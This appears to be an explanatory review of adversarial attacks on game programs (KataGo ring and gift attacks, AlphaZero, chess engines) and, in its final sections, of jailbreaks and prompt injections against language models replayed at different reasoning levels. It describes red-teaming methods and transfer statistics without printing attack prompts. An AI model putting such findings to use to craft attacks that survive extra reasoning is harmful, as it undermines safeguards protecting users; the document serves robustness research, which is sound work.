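The hardest test used five games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, whose records FAR AI has published. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo one billion visits, a thousand times as many, at its last chance to avoid losing each game, and it still chose a losing move in all five. They had picked positions that KataGo had already got wrong once, so this doesn't mean that a billion visits never helps. But the games were chosen at random from the attacker's wins, so the positions were not rare exceptions. An unlimited search would eventually find the capture, so this is a search error in principle, but at any practical number of visits it is in effect an error of judgment.

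Go programmers already knew of one similar problem, which is that programs misjudge ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at every step. The result can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. More search makes the mistakes less frequent, but they still occur with thousands of playouts per move. Wu solved this in KataGo by writing a separate ladder-reading routine and feeding its results into the network.

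Wang and colleagues had no similarly simple patch for the cyclic attack. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions from the attack, but Tseng and colleagues produced new cyclic adversaries that still beat it, though less often.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also played the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 rollouts. The adversary planned as though both opponents were KataGo, so it kept mispredicting their moves. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so these win rates still indicate a real weakness.

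Switching to another program reduced this adversary's win rate far more than adding search did, since it still won 72% of games against KataGo at ten million visits. Even switching to another version of KataGo can make a large difference. As the passing adversary trained against later KataGo networks, its win rate against the first network in its curriculum fell to about 22%, although that network was weaker. A test of transfer across compute therefore keeps the weights fixed.

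A person who understood the attack did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary had. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, a level at which even top professionals normally lose. In that game KataGo used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which was probably at least as strong as the network in the main experiments.

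Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Nine games give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 88%, and Leela Zero used less search than it had against the adversary. Pelrine's win rate was still far above the adversary's 6.1%. Much of the adversary's trouble with Leela Zero probably came from predicting the wrong opponent, which a human attacker can correct during the game. FAR AI reports that cyclic attacks also work on the programs Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

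On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program available there at the time. In the one loss, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine then won again with the same attack after giving the program a head start of nine stones, which would make a top human player almost certain to beat anyone.

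## Go programs trained to resist attack

KataGo's developers began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. Later networks beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 KataGo network using 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in a June 2024 paper, revised in January 2025. They trained new adversaries against each defended program and gave those programs up to 65,536 visits per move.

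### Three defences

KataGo's own defence was to start a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions. Tseng and colleagues attacked two of the resulting networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. They estimate that both are superhuman with only 64 visits.

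Two adversaries were trained against the December network. The "continuous" adversary still captures rings, but it nearly always builds the same shape inside them. The "gift" adversary instead gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

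In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. The continuous adversary had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but won 3% against the May network. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200 against the May network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, called "big" because it makes larger rings, which won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

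The researchers' own defence alternated between training a victim and training an adversary for nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo network. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. The final victim could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

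These victims needed some search to use what they had learned. During the last round of defence, the victim's win rate against the eighth adversary stayed at about 97% with 300 visits, but with eight visits it was 49% early in the round and 74% by the end. A test at very low search can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger of an attack that the victim has already trained against.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the final victim, not those from earlier rounds. The "atari" adversary leaves many of its stones in atari, meaning that they can be captured on the next move. The "stall" adversary starts the game by passing several times. Both still win by capturing rings.

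The last defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this local processing might cause the trouble with rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play until it reached roughly top-human strength at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

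The transformer also misjudged rings. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version with further training won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one ring position on a small 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits and 6.5% with 2,048. More search could correct this simple case, but it did not protect the transformer in full games.

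*ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In tests based on 24 games with ring patterns, this reduced the attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The tests used a known attack, so they do not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

### How much success each attack keeps

The table compares each adversary's win rates at two levels of victim search. "Success kept" is the win rate at the higher level divided by the win rate at the lower one.

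| Adversary | Victim | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Increase in search | Success kept | Victim's Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 | 16× | 42% | 70 |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 16× | 75% | 37 |
| Ninth-round | Nine-round victim | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 16× | 71% | 30 |
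| Atari | Nine-round victim | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 8× | 5% | 268 |
| Stall | Nine-round victim | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 8× | 5% | 304 |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% at 512 | Falls sharply above 1,024 | – | – | – |
| Transformer | Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 | – | – | – |

The atari and stall adversaries lost nearly all their success when the victim searched eight times as much, while the big and ninth-round adversaries kept more than 70% of theirs when the victim searched sixteen times as much. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests of the two groups covered different ranges of search as well as different ratios.

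The last column shows the victim's Elo gain per doubling of search, calculated from the win rates, to account for the different ratios. The KataGo project estimates that doubling the program's speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points in ordinary play. Each doubling helped the victim more than that against the atari and stall adversaries, but by only 30 to 70 points against the three more durable ones. Extra search usually helps less at high visit counts, which may explain part of the difference, but Tseng and colleagues' comparison with a copy of each victim also suggests that search helps less against these three adversaries than in ordinary play.

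The durable attacks also worked against victims that searched far more than those used in this round of training. The ninth-round adversary trained against victims with at most 512 visits, so 65,536 visits was 128 times as much. The big adversary trained against victims with at most 1,024 visits, so 65,536 was 64 times as much. However, neither attack was found purely at low compute. Both adversaries descend from the original cyclic adversary, which had trained against an undefended KataGo using up to 131,072 visits, so they may have inherited a strategy that already worked against deep search.

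An attack that fades at 4,096 visits can still beat a very strong Go program that searches less. The gift adversary won 91% of its games against a victim using 512 visits, eight times the search that the network needed to be superhuman.

### Why some attacks fade

The gift attack weakens with more search because the victim needs to search only a short way ahead to detect the danger. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post announcing the results, a KataGo developer described the mistake as a blind spot of two or three moves. The network's predictions did not change when the developer changed the repetition rule, so it apparently had not learned that the rule mattered in these positions, but a short search can still find that the recapture is forbidden.

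More search also makes the gift attack harder to set up. The victim has to examine the losing move enough to choose it, but not enough to see what follows. It plays valuable moves elsewhere if there are any, and otherwise looks more closely at the local position. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand with the original cyclic attack, won with the gift attack when KataGo used one visit. According to *Positional adversarial training*, several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones.

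Cyclic attacks do not have this limit, because the attacker can move the victim's decisive mistake further from the capture. Pelrine copied the big adversary's strategy and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. The continuous adversary's strategy was much harder to copy and took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the vision transformer at 65,536 visits and found that attack the easiest.

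Capturing a ring is not enough to make an attack durable, though, since the atari and stall adversaries also capture rings and their attacks fade as the victim searches more. In the atari attack, the victim makes a fatal connection and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. This gap between mistake and capture is shorter than cyclic attacks on the undefended KataGo seemed to need at 4,096 visits, which may be why the atari attack fades, although Tseng and colleagues did not test this directly. They were surprised that the stall attack faded and have no firm explanation.

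They also considered whether the durable adversaries lasted because they had trained for longer, but total training cannot be the whole explanation. Including training inherited from earlier adversaries, the continuous, big and ninth-round adversaries used between 3,671 and 7,337 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), and the three that faded used between 1,401 and 2,434. But the big adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of new training, while the gift adversary had about 1,700 and still faded.

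The adversary's starting point may matter more. The gift and atari adversaries both started from an early version of the original adversary that could beat KataGo only when KataGo searched very little. The continuous, big and ninth-round adversaries started from later versions that already worked when KataGo searched more. The stall adversary is the exception, because it also started from a late version. Tseng and colleagues think that chance and the order of opponents in training may determine which weakness an adversary ends up exploiting.

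Judging a defended system by one or two attacks is risky. Against the same victim at 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won 4% of games, the stall adversary 5% and the ninth-round adversary 59%. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the first two, they might have thought the victim was nearly safe at that level of search.

### Whether the adversaries won by searching more

The adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the 512 their victims used in the atari, stall and gift tests. All three attacks became less effective when the victim searched more, so the adversaries may have won only because they were looking further ahead.

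Tseng and colleagues kept the victims at 512 visits and varied the adversaries' search. With no search, the three adversaries still won 13% to 29% of games. With 64 visits, they won 55% to 91%, and the stall adversary did as well as it had with 600 visits.

The results don't fit the idea that only the ratio between the two players' search matters. If it were true, cutting the adversary's visits about ninefold should have lowered its win rate roughly as much as giving the victim eight times as many visits. But the atari and stall adversaries' win rates fell to 4% and 5% when the victim searched more, far below any of the win rates at 64 adversary visits. The durable attacks fit the idea even less well. The big adversary still won most of its games when the victim used 65,536 visits, 109 times as many as the adversary.

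Search does help the adversaries, since all three did much worse without it. But the tests kept the victim at 512 visits, so they don't show whether an adversary with far more search could make a weakened attack effective again when the victim uses 4,096 visits.

### What it costs to attack a victim that searches more

The atari adversary gives the clearest measurement of how much compute it takes to train an attack. After about 500 GPU-days of training, it won more than 60% of games against the nine-round victim at 256 visits. It needed slightly more than four times as much compute to reach similar success at 1,024 visits, mostly because each training game used more compute when the victim searched more. Progress then stalled at around 1,401 GPU-days, when the adversary was winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

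If the compute needed for an attack kept growing in proportion to the victim's search, a similar attack at 65,536 visits would take about 128,000 GPU-days, or about 4.5 times the 28,296 GPU-days used for the victim and all the adversaries it trained against. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits using 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the victim's total. Only 1,005 of those GPU-days went into training against this victim, which never used more than 512 visits in those games. An attacker can thus avoid much of the compute that deep search requires by starting from an attack that still works when the search increases.

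Nobody can tell in advance which attacks will suddenly improve with more training. The atari adversary's slowdown might have been permanent, or it might have come just before a jump like the original cyclic adversary's. Tseng and colleagues say they cannot predict how much more training it would need to win even 10% of games at 65,536 visits.

Starting with a victim that searched little also helped them find attacks. In the fourth round, they moved the adversary to a victim with 64 visits, but it won only 3% of games and did not seem to be improving. Training progressed much better after they cut the victim to four visits and then gradually raised the number. They estimate that they could have saved 420 GPU-days by doing this from the start.

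Win rates depended on how the victim chose its moves as well as on its number of visits. Some adversaries did much better in training than in evaluation because the victim chose its moves differently in each. The adversary trained against the vision transformer had reached 1,024 victim visits when Tseng and colleagues noticed a gap of about 14 percentage points between its training and evaluation win rates. After they matched the settings more closely, its win rate fell, and they had to return training to 256 visits.

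Defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the victims used 282. But each repair covers too few variations, and an adversary needs to find only one that the victim misjudges. The KataGo developer's comment on *Beyond the Board* lists some of the ways ring positions differ, including the size of the ring, whether it encloses a safe space of its own, and how many liberties each nearby group has. These features combine into a huge number of cases, and self-play rarely produces any of them.

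### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in a March 2026 interview that the program now correctly judges the "vast majority" of the positions it used to get wrong (Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, March 23, 2026). He attributed the improvement to the many more examples its developers have added by hand, but said that some unusual combinations still fool it. He compared the remaining weaknesses to needles in a haystack and said that no one knows how to make neural networks reliably robust to these positions.

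The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are no longer KataGo's strongest. The project released a larger type of network in May 2024 and a much stronger one in April 2026. On July 29, 2026, it released its first official version to support transformers, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and on August 25 it added the first of them to its main training run. No one appears to have published a win rate for a newly trained adversary against any of these networks. The earlier vision transformer's losses suggest that the new design may not have fixed the problem, but that network was much weaker and was not trained against ring positions.

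## Chess and other game engines

The ring attack depends on how KataGo evaluates connected groups of stones, and the passing attack depends on how a game of Go ends. Chess has no equivalent of either, but a chess engine can still stop searching too early or misevaluate a position no matter how long it searches.

### The horizon effect

Suppose a chess program looks one move ahead and evaluates positions by counting pieces. Capturing a pawn with its queen looks like a gain even if another pawn guards that square, because the search stops before the opponent takes the queen in reply. If the program also examines the opponent's next move, it finds the recapture and leaves the pawn alone.

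The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973. It can also make a program sacrifice material needlessly. Suppose the program is about to lose a trapped bishop. It can first sacrifice a pawn to force a response, which delays the bishop's capture beyond the search depth. The program then rates the sacrifice as if it had saved the bishop, and ends up losing both. Many engines reduce the problem with quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth while captures are still pending.

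Searching deeper does not help when the evaluation is wrong. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. White cannot win if Black's king has reached the corner where the pawn would promote and the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner. A program that only counts pieces puts White far ahead. Its evaluation is the same whether it looks five moves ahead or thirty, because White can keep moving pieces without losing anything. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but most searches don't reach that far. Modern engines usually have special knowledge of this ending, but they can't have it for every such position.

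According to *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, does not examine every line to the depth it reports. It follows promising lines further and cuts others short. It may therefore miss a strong reply in a line it cuts short until the search is deep enough that it no longer does so.

### A trained opponent for AlphaZero

The closest parallel to the KataGo experiments is *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022), which trained adversaries to play Go against two versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. As in the KataGo work, the victim stayed frozen, and the adversary used the victim's policy output to predict its replies. The victim itself used 800 simulations per move, a number comparable to visits because a simulation is one playout.

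They wanted to estimate AlphaZero's exploitability, which measures how badly a program does against the opponent best suited to beat it. If u(b, π) is opponent b's average result against the frozen program π, and v* is the result when both sides play perfectly, then

exploitability of π = max u(b, π) − v*, taken over every possible opponent b

Nobody can compute this for Go, but any trained adversary gives a lower limit.

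That limit depended heavily on how the adversary was trained. When it trained directly against AlphaZero with 800 simulations, it won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. Timbers and colleagues then trained the adversary against AlphaZero with one simulation and raised the number in steps to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They report that this raised the win rate to around 90%, but don't state how many simulations AlphaZero used at that win rate. Wang and colleagues read the paper's graph as showing 90% without search and 65% at 800 simulations. Even 65% is well above the win rates from direct training, although the adversary may also have trained for longer in total.

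On that reading, AlphaZero gained about 270 Elo points against the adversary with 800 times as much search, or 28 per doubling. This is slightly less than the nine-round victim gained per doubling against its most durable adversary. But Timbers and colleagues kept training the adversary as AlphaZero's search increased, so the result doesn't show how well a fixed attack would have kept working. Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero, with 800 simulations, played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

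The version of AlphaZero that was better at ordinary Go was easier to exploit by direct training. It won about 77% of games against the other version, but lost 40% of games to its adversary, while the other version lost 20% to its own. These loss rates may partly reflect how hard each version's weaknesses were to find, since gradual training raised the adversary's win rate so much.

Timbers and colleagues also tested their method in chess, poker and several smaller games, but did not report how the results changed with the victim's compute. In chess, the victim moved at random. A perfect player would presumably win every game against it, but the trained adversary got only 90% of the possible score, so a lower bound from this method can be well below the true value.

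In poker, the adversary won 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) from a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. An older, poker-specific method had won 0.5 to 0.8 big blinds per hand from the original Slumbot, but it won about four when researchers restricted it to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds.

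### Adding harmless stones to the board

Another way to attack a game program is to look for single positions that it misplays. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They used a copy of KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the stones barely changed either side's chances. The attack succeeded if the program under test chose a good move in the original position but, once the stones were added, chose one that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. In a separate version, they tried to make the program misjudge the winning chances by at least that much.

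The attack was tested against KataGo at five levels of search, on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. The table shows the share of games with at least one position where the attack succeeded.

| KataGo's simulations | Bad move, one added stone | Bad move, up to two stones | Wrong estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
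| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

A little search did not help KataGo choose better moves. With one added stone, the attack worked in three more games at five simulations than at one, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came between 25 and 50 simulations. Lan and colleagues did not test more than 50 simulations, which is well below the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

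These were adaptive attacks, because Lan and colleagues searched for new positions at each level. The search for bad moves took roughly 50 times as much computation per game at 50 simulations as at one, counting every neural network evaluation, including those used for checking.

The mistakes that remained with search were also harder for people to recognise. Amateur players who reviewed a sample of successful attacks could identify every bad move by a program without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search.

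Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and in these positions the move history makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could control KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a game into the positions they found.

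Their analysis supports part of this objection. The attack often worked because KataGo relied too much on the last move. They had KataGo evaluate each position twice, with different moves listed as the most recent, and averaged the two policies. Without any search, this reduced the attack's success to 58% with one stone and 89% with up to two, lower than with 25 simulations. In this case, a targeted correction using two network evaluations worked better than a search using about 25.

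Lan and colleagues also attacked a program that plays NoGo, a variant of Go in which captures are illegal. In 10 of 20 games, they found positions where the attack worked, but the program was playing without search.

### Chess engines that disagree with themselves

People can't reliably judge a superhuman chess engine's evaluation of a single position, but they can check whether its evaluations are consistent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this with Leela Chess Zero, which, like KataGo, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. If the players swap positions, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either, if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The evaluation also shouldn't change much after a player makes the only legal move or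 the move Leela recommends.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. For the recommended-move check, Fluri and colleagues varied how much Leela searched, using positions from human games. The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than a given amount after the recommended move.

| Leela's visits | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 1 |
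|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 800 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The main test covered 400,000 positions at 400 visits. Scaled to that many positions, the share of changes above 0.25 would be about 45,000 failures at one visit, 2,000 at 100 visits and 120 at 3,200 visits.

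Fluri and colleagues describe this improvement as slow, because increasing visits eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But failures fell far faster than the cyclic adversary's success against KataGo, which fell by only about a quarter when KataGo's search increased about 2,400-fold. There were only about 6% as many failures above 0.25 at 3,200 visits as at 100, so if Fluri and colleagues used the same positions at every level, at most about 6% of the failures at 100 visits can have survived at 3,200.

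The two results differ partly because Fluri and colleagues sampled ordinary positions, while the cyclic adversary had learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudges. Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for boards that Leela evaluated differently after a half-turn. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies. With 1,600 visits, 0.9% to 1.2% of the positions the algorithm examined produced a difference above 0.25, compared with 0.4% of random positions. The targeted search's failure rate was also higher than the 0.6% found for random positions in the main test of rotations and reflections, even though Leela used only 400 visits in that test.

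### Deeper search in Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with an older, hand-written evaluation. To match Leela's strength at 400 visits, the neural version needed to search about 81,000 positions and the older one about 4.1 million. The older version was generally more consistent, so they reran it with 81,000 positions to see whether its extra search was the reason.

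The engine failed much more often with less search. After a rotation or reflection, 12.4% of evaluations changed by more than 0.25 when it searched 81,000 positions, compared with 1.2% in the larger search. In the other three checks, the share was 4.4% to 5.6% with less search and 1.4% to 1.7% with more. The paper gives the size of the larger search as 4.1 million positions in one place and 1.4 million in another, so the increase was between 17-fold and 50-fold.

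A later study found an even stronger effect of depth. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies in Stockfish using metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs. Martin and colleagues reproduced the inconsistencies at the original depth of 10 plies (a ply is one player's turn). Stockfish was much more consistent when they searched deeper, used positions from real games and tried other versions of the engine. Because they made all these changes, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from depth. However, Martin and colleagues also report that every position has a depth beyond which the inconsistency disappears.

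This is compatible with the failures that remained in Fluri and colleagues' larger search, because avoiding them may take more depth than an engine can reach in practice, as with KataGo's ring mistakes.

### From an inconsistency to a winning attack

If an engine gives two equivalent positions different values, at least one value must be wrong. The error may still be harmless, because the engine might choose the best move anyway or an opponent might have no way to reach the position. An attacker has to reach a position where the error makes the engine choose a worse move, as the cyclic adversary did in Go. None of these chess experiments tested whether an opponent could do this.

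Some of the errors would matter in a real game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. Leela had missed the checkmate but found it as soon as it searched from the next position, much as in the horizon effect.

Consistency checks are much worse at finding errors that survive deep search. An engine that misjudges a position and its mirror image in the same way passes the test. The piece-counting program would pass in the bishop ending, because White has the same extra pieces however the board is turned. KataGo would probably pass for most of a cyclic attack, because it keeps rating its position as winning from one move to the next until shortly before it loses the ring of stones.

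## Successful prompts replayed on models that reason longer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct language-model test of whether attacks found at one level of inference compute work at another. The test used o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and prompts written by people, though most of the paper concerns automated attacks.

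### One hundred prompts at five levels

Forty red-teamers tried to get the model to break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremist content and self-harm. They worked at five levels of inference compute without knowing which level they faced. The researchers randomised the order of the levels and rotated people between batches to vary the tactics used at each level. The red-teamers continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level, 100 in all.

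The researchers then tried each prompt at the four levels other than the one it came from, so they tested 80 prompts at each level. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Compute level | Average attempts per successful new prompt | Success of prompts from the other levels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 36% | 27–47% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 30% | 21–41% |
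| 3 | 15.6 | 21% | 14–31% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 20% | 13–30% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 19% | 12–29% |

Finding a new attack took about twice as many attempts on average at level 5 as at level 1, with little difference among the three levels in between. These averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the true number of attempts needed at level 5 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.7 times the number at level 1.

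Replayed prompts also worked less often at the highest level. About 29 of the 80 worked at level 1 and 15 at level 5. The difference is 17 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 31, so it is unlikely to be chance. The counts at levels 3, 4 and 5 were 17, 16 and 15, which are too close to show whether reasoning beyond level 3 gave any further protection. The steps between levels may also be unequal, because the levels are requested settings and the table gives no token counts.

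The table also doesn't give a separate success rate for prompts from level 1 replayed at level 5. The 19% at level 5 pools 20 prompts from each of the four lower levels. Since 15 of the 80 worked, the success rate of the 20 from level 1 could be anything from 0% to 75%.

Pooling also makes levels 1 and 5 harder to compare. Both were tested on the same 60 prompts from levels 2 to 4, but the other 20 prompts for level 1 were those that had worked at level 5, and the other 20 for level 5 were those that had worked at level 1. If attacks that succeed at level 5 tend to be stronger, level 1 had the harder test. The 20 prompts that differed could, in principle, account for the whole gap of 14 successes.

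Prompts that beat a stronger defence often transfer better. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed 2,679 successful prompt injections from a public competition on a range of models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus. These results compare different models, and the gap between two reasoning levels of one model may be much smaller.

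### Prompts that worked by luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can get a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. Suppose a red-teamer tries a prompt that works one time in five, happens to succeed, and saves it. If the prompt is replayed many times at the same reasoning level, it will succeed only about 20% of the time. A tester who replayed a collection of such prompts at a higher reasoning level and saw 20% succeed might conclude that the extra reasoning had stopped four-fifths of the attacks, when it had made no difference.

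This is a selection effect, and it also occurs when some of the prompts are reliable. Let p be the chance that a prompt works, and suppose the tester tries each prompt once and keeps those that succeed. On replay at the same level, the expected success rate of the kept prompts is

E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the prompts tried. Take 90 prompts that each work 10% of the time and ten that each work 90% of the time. About nine from each group will succeed on the first try. When the tester replays those 18 prompts, they will succeed 50% of the time on average, even though every one of them worked before.

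Repeated attempts can make even weak prompts look successful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times each. An AI judge counted at least one answer as a successful attack for half of the requests, but counted none when the model answered each request only once. A tester who saved the successful requests would have a collection that nearly always fails on replay. Errors by the judge make this worse, because selecting successes from many answers also selects those the judge wrongly marked as harmful.

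Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how often successful prompts work again. Their method tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request until one works, so it is especially likely to find prompts that succeed by luck. They sent the successful text prompts to the same model 100 more times, and the average success rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With sampling randomness at its minimum, most prompts either worked consistently or failed consistently.

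Attacks from other collections work more often when replayed. Dziemian and colleagues found that at least half of the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the model they had originally succeeded against. The same-model success rate thus varies too much between studies for a tester to rely on another study's figure.

### Replaying prompts at their own level

To separate luck from the effect of compute, a tester needs a baseline success rate for each prompt, measured on fresh attempts at the compute level where the prompt was found.

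Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) included this kind of baseline when comparing models in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They took 62 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each a fixed sequence of inputs, and replayed each attack three times on every model. The attacks succeeded in 67% of replays on the model they had originally beaten and 12% of replays on the others. A third of the replays failed even on the original model, perhaps partly because Jain and colleagues defined success conservatively. Switching models therefore doesn't account for all of the 88% failure rate on the other models.

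In the OpenAI study, the researchers replayed prompts only at compute levels other than the one where each had first succeeded. A same-level baseline would have taken 100 replays on top of the 400 they ran. As it stands, the recorded success at a prompt's own level follows many attempts by a red-teamer, while the replay figure appears to come from a single try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing attack success rates that measure different things, which they liken to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

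Every replayed prompt had gone through the same kind of selection, so the selection effect doesn't explain why prompts did worse at level 5 than at level 1. It does affect how to interpret the 19%. The prompts replayed at level 1 had all succeeded at a higher level, yet 64% of them failed at level 1, where new attacks were easiest to find. If more reasoning never makes a prompt more likely to succeed, these prompts would work at most about 36% of the time at the levels where they first succeeded, and luck would explain most of the failures.

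On that assumption, the 19% at level 5 is better compared with about 36% than with 100%. Extra reasoning would then have roughly halved the success rate of replayed prompts, rather than stopping four-fifths of them. This estimate is loose because the two levels faced partly different prompts and because the assumption can fail. In some of the same paper's automated attacks, for example, the model needed a certain amount of compute before it could follow the attacker's instructions at all.

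The saved prompts are useful to an attacker even if luck played a part in their first success. At level 5, the red-teamers needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, so about 4% of their new attempts worked. Prompts saved from lower levels worked there 19% of the time, more than four times as often. At level 1, 9% of new attempts and 36% of saved prompts worked. The red-teamers had therefore found prompts that were much better than their average attempt, even though most replays failed.

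### Attacks found on cheap stand-in models

Testers sometimes search for attacks on a different, cheaper model instead of lowering the target model's reasoning budget. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant text that makes reasoning models get mathematics problems wrong. Searching on DeepSeek R1, their main target, was slow and expensive, so they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper non-reasoning model from the same family.

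Rajeev and colleagues began with 1,618 problems that V3 had answered correctly and allowed up to 20 rounds of changes to each. V3 got 574 of the altered problems wrong. When they gave those 574 problems to R1, it got about 114 wrong, a transfer rate of 20%.

Some of these successes were not real. When the researchers checked the altered problems that R1 had got wrong, only 60% still had the same meaning as the originals. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the correct human solution. That leaves about 55 clear successes, just under 10% of the 574. The true transfer rate could be higher, because some of the attacks that worked only on V3 had probably changed the problem too.

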